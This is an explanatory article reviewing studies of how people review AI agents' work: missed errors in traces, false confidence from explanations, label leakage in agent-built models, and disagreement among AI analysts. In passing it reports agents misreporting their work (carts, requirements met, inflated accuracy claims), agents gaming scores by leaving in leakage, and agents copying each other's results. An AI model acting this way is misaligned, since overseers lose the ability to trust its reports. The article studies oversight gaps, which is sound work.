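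A separate provision, Article 26(6), requires organisations that use a high-risk system to keep logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP. Six months of logs would have covered even the 60-day silence in Wu's study, but a mistake that surfaces in an annual review could be older than the oldest log kept.

It is uncertain how much detail regulators will expect. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, an abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough when people and AI work together. It argues that many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which those logs don't record. This is one interpretation of Article 12, which is broadly worded. Article 12 does not mention prompts, raw tool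 replies or the final state of a database, so a developer who wants to reconstruct a silent error should not treat the legal minimum as a complete list.

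## What people miss when they review an agent's work

A reviewer can use a complete log to find where an answer went wrong, but only by looking in the right place. Reviewers rarely read everything. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers said they oversee agents by spot-checking and using rules of thumb. In another study they cite, four software engineers paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details.

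*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what reviewers miss. It reports three studies, each with 12 people, of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent operates a web browser. The system's trace describes every step in text, with summaries and screenshots. All the participants worked at a large technology company and were familiar with AI agents, so members of the public might do worse.

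### Ten wrong answers in twelve attempts

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could correct it while it worked. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Attempts | Wrong | A typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order a Hawaiian pizza | 9 | 1 | The log reported three items in the cart, which held only two |
| Save all of a website's tuna appetisers to a file | 10 | 5 | The agent did not scroll through the appetiser section |
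| Calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 | The agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one |

The aquarium question concerned two adults and two children, aged five and two, who would visit four times in a year. For six users, the agent estimated the youth price. Only three of them noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. Some of the ten failures were therefore not oversights, since the users saw a problem but could not fix it.

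The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed, one after the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

### Three shorter displays

Many participants found the trace long and repetitive. For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries, each linked to highlighted screenshots:

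- The *flowchart* shows the agent's main actions in order.
- The *citation* display explains the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that open the supporting screenshots.
- The *specification* lists the requirements that a correct answer must meet, then the assumptions the agent made. For a museum membership, one assumption was that the family would bring no guests.

Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether an agent's finished answers were right. The agent ran GPT-4o, which is much older than current models.

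| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best but took longest, and participants using it went back to the full trace more often. The comparison is rough because each display came with its own three tasks, so the errors shown with the specification may have been easier to find. Each display's percentage is also based on only 23 judgements of wrong answers, and the gap between best and worst is six judgements.

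### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

The final interface combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it opened the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong, and this time the agent used GPT-5.

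The researchers measured the differences with Hedges' *g*, an effect size that divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when the participant found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
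| Confidence when the participant missed the error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

In the last row, the averages differ by 1.18 points and the typical spread is about 1.34 points. Dividing the difference by the spread gives 0.88, which a correction for small samples reduces to 0.85.

The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer right answers. Participants rejected two with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. The published averages imply that they recognised the same number of wrong answers, 13 of 24, with each interface.

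The green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand, following the agent's account. If the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a tick. A language model filling in the list from the same trace could easily make the same mistake.

Samples of 12 support only rough conclusions. The interval for time includes zero, so the new interface may not save any. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, so the study can't rule out an effect in either direction. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero. But the sample is large enough to show that people often miss errors. If the 24 judgements were independent, finding 13 errors would put the true detection rate between about 33% and 74%.

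A second study found a similar pattern with a different interface. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) report in *HANSEL* that only about a quarter of the steps in 96 web-agent traces mattered for checking the answer. Their tool, also called HANSEL, picks out the pages the agent relied on and reopens them as live pages with the agent's filters and search terms in place. Fourteen people used it for four tasks and an ordinary display with source links for another four.

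With HANSEL, the average time for correctly completed tasks fell from 168 to 130 seconds, and confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants submitted the right one in 19 of 28 cases (67.9%), compared with 17 of 28 (60.7%) with the ordinary display, a difference that could easily be chance. In both studies, a better display clearly made people more confident but not clearly more accurate, so a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that the review worked.

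### Why a sensible process persuades people

In the second Microsoft study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." The flowchart, which shows the process most prominently, had the lowest detection rate.

A sensible process, like a fluent report, is weak evidence that the result is correct, because right and wrong runs can share the same outline and differ only in a detail it leaves out. An agent that opens the aquarium's website, collects the prices and multiplies them has followed a good plan whether it read the youth price or guessed it. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

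People do catch some mistakes by reading the agent's process. One participant rejected an answer because the agent had no step for checking whether a reviewer had a child. But an outline is much more likely to reveal a missing step than one the agent carried out badly.

Displays that mark failures also leave silent errors unmarked. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes a visual trace for coding agents that colours failed actions red. The 12 experienced users interviewed for its design distrusted summaries written by agents and wanted to see the actions themselves. Red marks should help them find a command that crashed, but a guessed price or an ignored filter would look like any other step because no action failed.

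*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether explanations help people who cannot check an answer themselves. High school graduates judged DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers with one of five kinds of explanation, and 25 people saw each kind.

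| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right, but the table only partly supports this. The full reasoning made people accept more right answers but left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it helped overall without helping them find errors. The one-sided argument made people accept more right and wrong answers. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against, but with only about 100 judgements in each group, a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

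Other experiments also suggest that reasoning can persuade people of wrong answers. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, people followed wrong AI suggestions more often when those suggestions came with written reasoning. Highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that when the model was wrong, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were significantly less accurate than unaided raters. Raters who saw the evidence and reasoning without the verdict did slightly worse than unaided raters, but the difference could have been due to chance. It may therefore help to look at the evidence before reading the agent's conclusion.

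A better display can help reviewers find an error that is visible on the page. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 125 people checked solutions to school mathematics problems. Most of the solutions contained an error in one step. The detection rate was 73.5% for people reading plain text and between 80.6% and 85.6% for people using interactive versions, which let them move through the steps or showed the steps as a diagram. These readers had the original problem and every calculation in front of them, whereas someone reviewing an agent's work often lacks the fact that would expose the error.

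### What the agent never looked at

A trace lists what the agent did, so reviewers have to work out for themselves what it should have done. One participant said of citations, "We can only validate by the path they go through." When the agent failed to scroll through the appetiser section, the recipes it missed did not appear in its account. A reviewer could confirm that every recipe in the file contained tuna without learning that some were missing.

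In the final Microsoft study, every participant said that the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task. Some wondered whether it had missed better sources, and several wanted to check with a search engine.

A display can make some gaps visible. One participant preferred the specification because it showed when the agent had failed to find something, while the other two designs suggested confidence with little basis. The final interface also distinguished requirements that the evidence contradicted from those for which the agent had found no evidence.

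HANSEL can expose an answer that has no source. In one run, a user wanted the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum in Philadelphia, and the agent answered from what it called "domain knowledge". It had visited no page that supported the answer, so HANSEL would show an empty list. Incomplete evidence is harder to notice. If an agent compares three shops when the user expected ten, the three pages look like good evidence unless the user counts them.

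### Business users judging data analyses

People also miss flaws in plain view. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, August 2025) reports how well marketing and sales professionals could judge AI data analyses. None of them had worked in programming or data science, so the results may not apply to trained analysts.

Ten people reviewed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a fictional television company. Llama 3.1 70B had written and run the code, and participants read a plain-language account of its methods and results. The researchers corrected these accounts where they did not match the code, but the flaws in the analyses came from the model's own choices.

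Participants did not detect any flaw consistently. Many flaws caught the attention of only one person, and nobody noticed some of the serious ones. About 41% of the flaws on the combined list from authors and participants required neither technical nor marketing knowledge. Two examples show how much detection varied:

- One task asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed.
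- Another task asked for the settings that would maximise sales. The AI never considered spending more on advertising than the company had spent before, and nobody noticed.

Participants needed only marketing knowledge to spot other flaws. Most did not notice that the AI had ignored seasonality when explaining sudden peaks in sales, although they would probably have thought of holidays in their own work. Virk and Liu suggest that people struggle to apply what they know in an unfamiliar technical setting. Participants were also better at spotting explicit mistakes than omissions. When the AI chose which factors to add to a sales forecast, nobody named a missing one.

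Every task included a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. The three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee. The study shows that people can miss serious flaws even when they expect mistakes and have a financial reason to look for them. It can't show whether the warning helped, because nobody worked without it.

Virk and Liu then tried two changes with 18 new participants and new AI answers to the same tasks. They divided each account into clearly separate steps, and for half of each person's tasks they also listed two alternatives to each step. Eight of the nine people who saw the steps without alternatives noticed that the AI had tested a single price, compared with only four of the nine who saw both.

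The alternatives were often technical and may have distracted people from a simple mistake. But on four of the other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, perhaps because the alternatives made them think harder. Each group had nine people, so any of these differences could be due to chance. The single price was also the only flaw for which clear steps alone made a substantial difference.

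### When people decide to check

Participants in these experiments knew they were supposed to look for errors, but in everyday use people first have to decide whether to look. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults. The questions covered generative AI in general, so the results are only a rough guide to how people treat agents.

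Of 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked results at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did. About 24% said they rarely or never checked. These figures are self-reported, and people may check less often than they say. A quarter described comparing the output with other sources, such as websites or search results.

People who skipped checks often said the task was unimportant or they trusted the AI. Others wanted to save time. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

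About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this habit fails when the output contains only errors that are hard to detect. It can also distort a user's view of how accurate the AI is. Suppose ten of an agent's 100 answers are wrong, but only two of those ten look odd. A user who checks just those two will believe that 98% of the answers are right, when only 90% are.

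Some respondents checked regularly at first and stopped once they trusted the results. If they had only checked suspicious answers, their trust would be based on an inflated success rate. As with the samples of runs described earlier, checking a few ordinary-looking answers at random gives a fairer estimate.

Respondents disliked general statements that AI can make mistakes and preferred direct advice to verify the results, though some wanted to know how to do so. The survey didn't test whether the wording they preferred led them to find more errors.

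### Forms of review that have some support

**Checking the result against its source** has the clearest rationale, because it can reveal errors in the agent's account. The user whose log reported three items could have opened the cart and counted two. HANSEL makes this check faster, though its effect on accuracy is uncertain. Without such help, people in that study often repeated the agent's search themselves, which loses much of the benefit of using an agent.

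The reviewer also needs to know which source to check. Wang and colleagues found 44 failed runs in which an agent had wrongly verified earlier work. Sixteen began with a fabrication and another 16 with a wrong decision, while others began with a misread observation or a faulty handoff between agents. To catch the error, the verifying agent would have had to look up where a fact came from in some runs, and inspect the records or reread the user's request in others. An instruction to "check the answer" doesn't tell a person or an agent which of these checks to make.

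**Checking requirements one by one** has mixed support. The specification had the highest detection rate of the three designs, and clear steps seemed to help business users notice the single price. But the final Microsoft interface also listed requirements, and participants did not find more errors with it. A list might work better if users write it before they read the answer and tick each item only after seeing the source, but none of these studies tested that.

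**Stating assumptions** also has mixed support. Participants in the Microsoft studies praised the lists of assumptions, and two used them to find errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea with 214 people who reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions before judging the draft, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

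The group that only looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the "what if" group, not with the group that had no questions. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of an accurate judgement were less than half as high with the assumption questions as with no questions. The experiment therefore gives weak support for asking users to find assumptions themselves. It did not test whether users benefit when the agent lists its assumptions for them.

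Along with using these methods, a user could check whether each price in the aquarium answer appears on the aquarium's own website, whether it is for residents or visitors, and which day it applies to. These checks would have exposed the estimated youth price and the assumption about where the family lived, and they take less time than reading the whole trace.

### What only the user knows

People miss many errors when they review an agent's work, but some of the review can be automated. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, an AI tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks the trace against them. In 424 customer-service runs, it found violations that a check of the final outcome missed. However, it can only apply rules that somebody has written down.

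Users often have requirements they have not written down. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted different calculations. One wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one only weekend prices, and each could be right for that person. Another participant saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough", though an automatic check for completeness would have rejected the file.

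People discover some of their requirements only during the task. Several participants added dishes to their order after seeing the menu, and others changed the format they wanted after seeing the output. Asking for every preference in advance would have missed these changes.

An agent's choices may depend on details unrelated to the user, such as a website's layout. One museum's website showed all its prices on a single page, and the agent assumed that the family lived in Washington. The aquarium's website required residents to tick a box, and there the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. An automatic check could confirm that the agent had copied either price correctly, but it could not determine which one applied without information about where the family lived. The user knows this and would spot the mistake at once if the answer began, "These prices are for visitors from outside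 Washington."

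## Data analysis by agents and by human experts

Users may need training to see a mistake in data analysis because it often lies in the method, whereas anyone who knows where a family lives can correct an aquarium price. The marketing and sales professionals in Virk and Liu's study had no such training. In a later study, people with and without a background in data science did a task that contained a trap.

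### A model that predicts its own label

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals at a large technology company: five data scientists, five software engineers, five product managers and five designers. Each had 30 minutes to use GitHub Copilot's agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The company had used the same task to hire data scientists, giving candidates several days but no AI. The data described employees' working habits but did not record who had left, a gap noted in the written instructions.

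A model learns to predict an outcome from examples where the outcome, or *label*, is known. The data had no label, so participants had to construct a substitute. Suppose an agent labels anyone with fewer than five meeting hours a week as having "left", and then uses meeting hours to predict who leaves. The table shows the result for six invented employees.

| Employee | Meeting hours | Constructed label | Model's prediction | What really happened |
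|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | Left | Left | Stayed |
| Ben | 4 | Left | Left | Left |
| Chloe | 9 | Stayed | Stayed | Left |
| Dev | 11 | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |
| Eva | 14 | Stayed | Stayed | Left |
| Finn | 16 | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |

The predictions match the label for all six employees, so the agent reports 100% accuracy. But they match what really happened for only three, which is no better than tossing a coin. The model has learned the rule the agent used to create the labels. This is *label leakage*, where a model's inputs contain the answer or something that reveals it. Testing the model on new employees would not expose the problem, because the agent would label them with the same rule.

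Removing meeting hours from the inputs would stop the leakage, but the model would still predict who has few meetings. The company would need records of departures to test whether the model can predict them.

When Ma and colleagues gave an agent the whole task in a single prompt, it introduced label leakage by default and reported an accuracy of about 0.90 or higher. In the study itself, 15 participants each submitted a notebook (a document that combines code, results and text) with a trained model. Eleven of the notebooks had label leakage, and none of the participants who submitted them noticed. The researchers chose the task because it reliably produces this mistake, so the study is weak evidence of how common the mistake is in ordinary work. It is better evidence that people miss the mistake when it occurs.

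GPT-5.6 Terra, which drafted scores for the notebooks, also sometimes missed leakage. Human graders checked all 160 scores and corrected 15, mostly on the item about leakage.

### What expertise changed

Ma and colleagues classified eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on their self-rated experience and confidence in data science. After the task, the researchers tested participants' understanding with five questions, such as which inputs their model used and how they had constructed the label.

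| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the full analysis and produced example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average score for validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average score for understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Had leakage, among those who trained a model | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

Experts understood their work better than novices on average, but were almost as likely to submit a model with leakage. Only two participants, both expert data scientists, showed that they had recognised or deliberately avoided the leakage. Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding. The experts with low scores had left most of the work to the agent. One gave the work to three subagents, did not look at their intermediate steps, and ran out of time to review the result.

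The way participants started made a large difference to how much they finished.

| First step | People | Experts among them | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted the task into the agent | 9 | 3 | 82% | 51% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 1 | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and divided up the task | 5 | 4 | 18% | 65% |

People who made more of the decisions themselves tended to finish less (rank correlation −0.59) but understand more (+0.73). Two novice designers submitted complete notebooks but scored zero for understanding, while a third designer spent the session asking questions and built almost nothing.

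The evidence is weaker for Ma and colleagues' conclusion that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Participants with high understanding scored 62% for validity and those with low understanding 51%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The scoring may also have favoured unfinished work, because a notebook without a model could not lose points for leakage. Half an hour is also very short for this task, so experts who worked carefully might have finished with more time.

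Two participants had agents check the work. One asked agents whether the notebook included everything the task required, and the other had agents criticise each other. Both participants missed the leakage. The notebooks they submitted were complete, but a complete notebook can still have a meaningless label.

Participants who had said beforehand that they trusted AI and were comfortable delegating to it were more confident in their output (correlation 0.68) and more satisfied, but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. A manager who receives an analysis therefore learns little about its quality from its author's confidence.

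The manager also cannot rely on the author's account of how closely they supervised the agent. Seven of the twelve novices and three of the eight experts were less involved than they had said they usually were. The unfamiliar task may explain some of this gap.

Participants also reviewed a flawed analysis without AI help. About 70% noticed that it wrongly excluded people who did not use a particular tool. But nobody noticed that the text discussed the implications of a negative relationship even though the reported correlation was −0.005, which is practically zero. People can miss a mismatch between a claim and its evidence even when no agent is helping them.

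### How to find leakage

Researchers made data leakage errors long before they had agents. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes implausibly high performance from one or a few inputs as the warning sign of label leakage. It advises researchers to define when the model must make its prediction, trace where each input came from, and remove any input that would not yet be available. For example, a model that predicts departures in June should not use a form that employees fill in when they resign.

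The guide also suggests shuffling the labels at random and repeating the whole analysis. Accuracy should fall to chance, and if it doesn't, information is leaking somewhere in the procedure. But the attrition model would pass this test. Once the labels are shuffled, meeting hours no longer predict them, so accuracy falls just as it would for a sound model.

A more direct check is to compare the columns that define the label with the model's input columns. Ordinary code can do this, and any overlap needs an explanation. The check would miss near-duplicates, such as an input that counts meetings when the label is defined by meeting hours. To catch these, a developer could train the model on each input alone and look for any that predicts the label almost perfectly.

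An agent that tries to maximise a score has an incentive to leave leakage in its analysis. *LeakBench* found that when such an agent chooses both the inputs and the evaluation method, it can reintroduce well-known mistakes in clinical prediction while its score improves. Choosing analyses by their reported accuracy may therefore favour flawed ones.

Stronger LLMs seem to avoid some kinds of leakage. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), agents built models to predict financial outcomes over 20 days and stated the scores they expected. Some agents tested their models on randomly chosen time periods. Neighbouring periods share many of the same 20 days, so the training data already contained much of the answer. In 26 of the 28 runs that used this method, the agent claimed a score more than 0.2 above the one its model got. In one set of conditions, Claude Sonnet chose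 random periods in 18 of 35 runs, Opus in 5 and Fable in none. Fable cost 15 times as much per run as Sonnet, though, and a good instruction in the prompt also worked. Agents told to keep a gap between the periods overstated their scores by at most 0.049.

A proper test of the agents' models on other data later exposed these inflated claims. The attrition model would never be tested this way unless somebody recorded who left.

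### How far 150 AI analysts disagreed

Competent analysts often disagree about the same data, which limits how much a second analysis can show about whether a doubtful result is correct. In one study, 164 teams of finance researchers tested six hypotheses about financial markets on the same data. The differences between teams were about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis.

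Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, repeated that design with 150 Claude Code agents, 100 using Sonnet 4.6 and 50 using Opus 4.6. The agents received every trade and price quote for a large US stock fund from 2015 to 2024, about 7 billion rows. Each agent independently estimated the yearly change in six features of the market. The experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, while the human study had taken 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work. Each agent worked in a sealed environment because agents in unsealed trial runs had found and copied each other's results.

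The table shows four of the six features. Disagreement is the *interquartile range*, the width of the middle half of the estimates. All figures are in percentage points per year.

| Feature | Range across all agents | Main choice of method | Range among agents that made the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 0.11 to 0.25 |
| Effect of trades on the price | 10.34 | Which measure to use | 1.35 to 2.59, apart from one group of six agents |
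| Market efficiency | 2.43 | Signed or absolute values | 1.45 to 2.73 |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | 0.43 | Logarithms or original values | 0.003 to 0.11 |

Two sound analyses of trading volume can reach opposite conclusions. Agents that measured it in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be true if the share price rises. For example, if investors trade 100 shares at $200 one year and 80 shares at $400 in a later year, the number of shares falls by 20% but their value rises by 60%, from $20,000 to $32,000.

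The two studies used different data, so it is hard to say whether the agents disagreed more than human teams. The interquartile range of the agents' estimates was between 0.6 and 15 times the typical agent's statistical uncertainty, and more than three times for four of the six features. By that measure, agents disagreed at least as much as people on most questions.

However, the agents used a narrower range of methods than the human teams. All 150 agents fitted a trend line, and none used the method based on relative changes that 58% of the human teams chose. The instructions asked for an average change per year, which may have led the agents to fit a trend line.

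Much of the disagreement was between models. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose one family of measures and every Opus agent chose another. Gao and Xiao also ran 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, and 34 measured volume in shares. The range for volume among those agents was 1.7 points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. A user who ran only Codex would have seen near-agreement that volume had fallen, and might never have learned that it had risen in dollars.

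A model's preferences can also influence the experts who use it. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) cites an experiment that gave analysts' agents randomly assigned preferences, such as which outcome measure to use and which population to study. Expert analysts followed those preferences in 86% of their choices. Experts who use the same model may therefore agree partly because of its preferences.

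### Why AI peer review did not remove the disagreement

In the second stage of the experiment, each agent received written reviews from AI reviewers and revised its work. Many agents made substantial revisions, and 42% changed the measure they used. But disagreement among the agents stayed almost the same on all six features. On trading volume, 41% of agents moved towards the middle estimate and 40% moved away from it. Across all features, 28% moved towards the middle estimate and 36% moved away.

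The likely reason is that the reviewers had no mistake to correct. A reviewer can correctly point out that dollar volume depends on the share price, or that share volume ignores it. An agent that accepts such a comment switches to the other measure, and an agent using that measure may switch in the opposite direction.

In the third stage, agents saw the five highest-rated reports. Disagreement then fell by 80% to 99% among agents that ended up with the same kind of measure, but the agents seem to have been copying. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used a different family of measures adopted the one in the top reports. On volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good argument for either measure, the switches should have gone mostly one way.

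Gao and Xiao tested only one round of review with simple prompts, so a better procedure might do more. Still, their results support collecting each agent's answer before it sees the others'.

### Telling errors from defensible choices

An error gives a wrong answer under any reasonable reading of the question, while a defensible choice is one of several methods that a competent analyst could justify. In the eye-clinic study described earlier, leaving out 184 eligible eyes was an error, and reporting a hazard ratio per letter was a defensible choice. A user should correct errors and report defensible choices along with the results of the alternatives.

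When several analyses disagree, grouping them by method helps to separate differences in method from errors. Among agents that measured volume the same way, the range fell from 10.69 points to 0.25 or less, so the choice of measure explains nearly all the disagreement. On market efficiency, agents that made the same main choice still differed by 1.45 to 2.73 points. These remaining differences could come from further choices or from errors, so a reviewer should look there first, although a group that agrees closely may still share an error.

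Gao and Xiao used these lessons to build a system that examines published studies:

1. One agent reproduces the study's main result from the authors' data and code.
2. A second agent lists every choice in the analysis, with the alternatives to each.
3. A third agent grades each option as valid, questionable or invalid, before anyone has seen the results it would produce.
4. A fourth agent writes code that runs the selected combinations.
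5. A fifth agent checks that code against the list of options and the original data.

Grading the options before the results are known stops an agent from rejecting options because their results are inconvenient. For ten published studies, the agents listed 1,857 options and graded 952 as valid, 624 as questionable and 281 as invalid.

Some of the invalid options came from the published studies. One study of a policy that applied to whole areas treated smaller units within each area as separate evidence. If a policy covers five of ten regions, surveying 1,000 people gives much less evidence than 1,000 independent cases would, because everyone in a region shares the same local conditions. The published *p*-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the policy had no effect, was below 0.001. It rose to 0.15 after the system allowed for the shared conditions. The effect had the same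 direction in 95% of the 176 combinations that the system could estimate, but it was statistically significant in only 3%.

Whether an analytical choice is valid is partly a matter of judgement. Gao and Xiao had gpt-5.6-sol, a model from a second company, repeat the whole procedure. It gave 66% of the options on both lists the same grade as the first system had, and it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten studies. The models agreed where textbooks give a settled answer, as with the policy study, and disagreed where experts also disagree. For one study, the first system chose a significance test under which none of the 180 combinations supported the published conclusion, while the second chose another accepted test, under which 38% did.

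AI review worked much better on code than it had on methods. The checking agents found 5 faults serious enough to make the results untrustworthy and about 40 other major ones. In one case, an agent had labelled an invalid procedure as a randomisation test. In another, an agent had built a test that should have shown no effect, but the real effect had contaminated it. Both would have produced plausible numbers, and the checking agents caught both before a person reviewed the work. The checking agents had a specification to compare the code with, which the peer reviewers of the 150 reports lacked. Nobody planted known faults, so the share that the checking agents missed is unknown.

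A user can apply the same idea on a small scale by asking an agent to list its choices before it runs anything, and then to report the result for each reasonable alternative. "Volume rose 6.1% a year in dollars and fell 4.6% in shares" is more useful than either figure alone. Combining lists from different companies' models helps, because one model may miss a choice that another proposes. For one of the ten studies, the second model never proposed an adjustment for trends that already differed between the groups. In its analysis, 46% of combinations of choices supported the published conclusion, compared with 10% when the first system included the adjustment.

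### Human and AI teams checking published studies

Random assignment gives a fairer comparison of people and AI. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta, Marcoci et al., 2026) reports on the AI Replication Games, seven events in which 288 researchers checked published social science studies. They worked in 103 teams of about three, and each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from the original data and code, find coding errors, and propose two further tests of the conclusions.

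The organisers randomly assigned each team to one of three conditions. Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to work entirely through ChatGPT and could not read the article, the data or the code themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
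| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good further tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

A major error could affect the study's conclusions, such as a wrongly defined variable. AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as human-only teams, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.006). They found slightly more minor errors, but that difference could easily be chance. People with ChatGPT may have missed more major errors because they spent less time reading the code themselves, though the experiment did not test this.

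AI-led teams mainly failed by overlooking errors. They were no more likely than other teams to report errors that did not exist. A report of "no errors found" from an AI-led team was very weak evidence that a study was sound, which matters for anyone who uses an AI check as a filter.

In later focus groups, members of AI-assisted teams said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but their times did not differ significantly from those of human-only teams. Members of AI-led teams correctly thought that it had slowed them down.

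All seven events took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the AI figures are out of date. People in the AI-led condition also had to move files and code between ChatGPT and their own computers, which is awkward by today's standards. Brodeur and colleagues call the 37% a lower bound. The figures for human-only teams are still a useful benchmark for newer agents.

### What newer agents can do

Agents in 2026 reproduce published results much more reliably than earlier agents did. The agents in Gao and Xiao's system recovered the main results of all ten studies, and the whole assessment cost $28 to $96 per study. The success rate was this high partly because the researchers chose studies whose materials allowed reproduction.

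*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 221 tasks drawn from studies that are either fully reproducible or impossible to reproduce because data are missing. This avoided a weakness of earlier tests, which could mark an agent down for failing to reproduce a study that nobody could reproduce. Claude Code and Codex both reproduced a large share of the findings. But prompts could also nudge the agents towards results that confirmed a hypothesis, so a user who wants an unbiased check would do better not to reveal which result they hope for.

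Reproducing a number is also easier than judging whether it is right. An agent that reruns the original code will repeat any error in it. To ensure that an agent has recomputed a result rather than copied it from the article, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks* requires every value to match under a rule fixed in advance and to have a record linking it to the command that produced it.

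Gao and Xiao also provide the best sign that agents can now find errors that experts miss. In five of the ten studies, the authors made a specific claim about the soundness of their analysis that their own data did not support. For example, one article said that a different way of calculating uncertainty did not change the results, but every main result lost statistical significance when the agents tried it. These studies all passed peer review at a leading management journal. However, Gao and Xiao kept the studies anonymous and the detailed reports confidential, so outsiders can't check the findings, and the original authors might dispute some of them. They also did not have human experts examine the same studies, so it is unclear whether a careful human team would have found as much.

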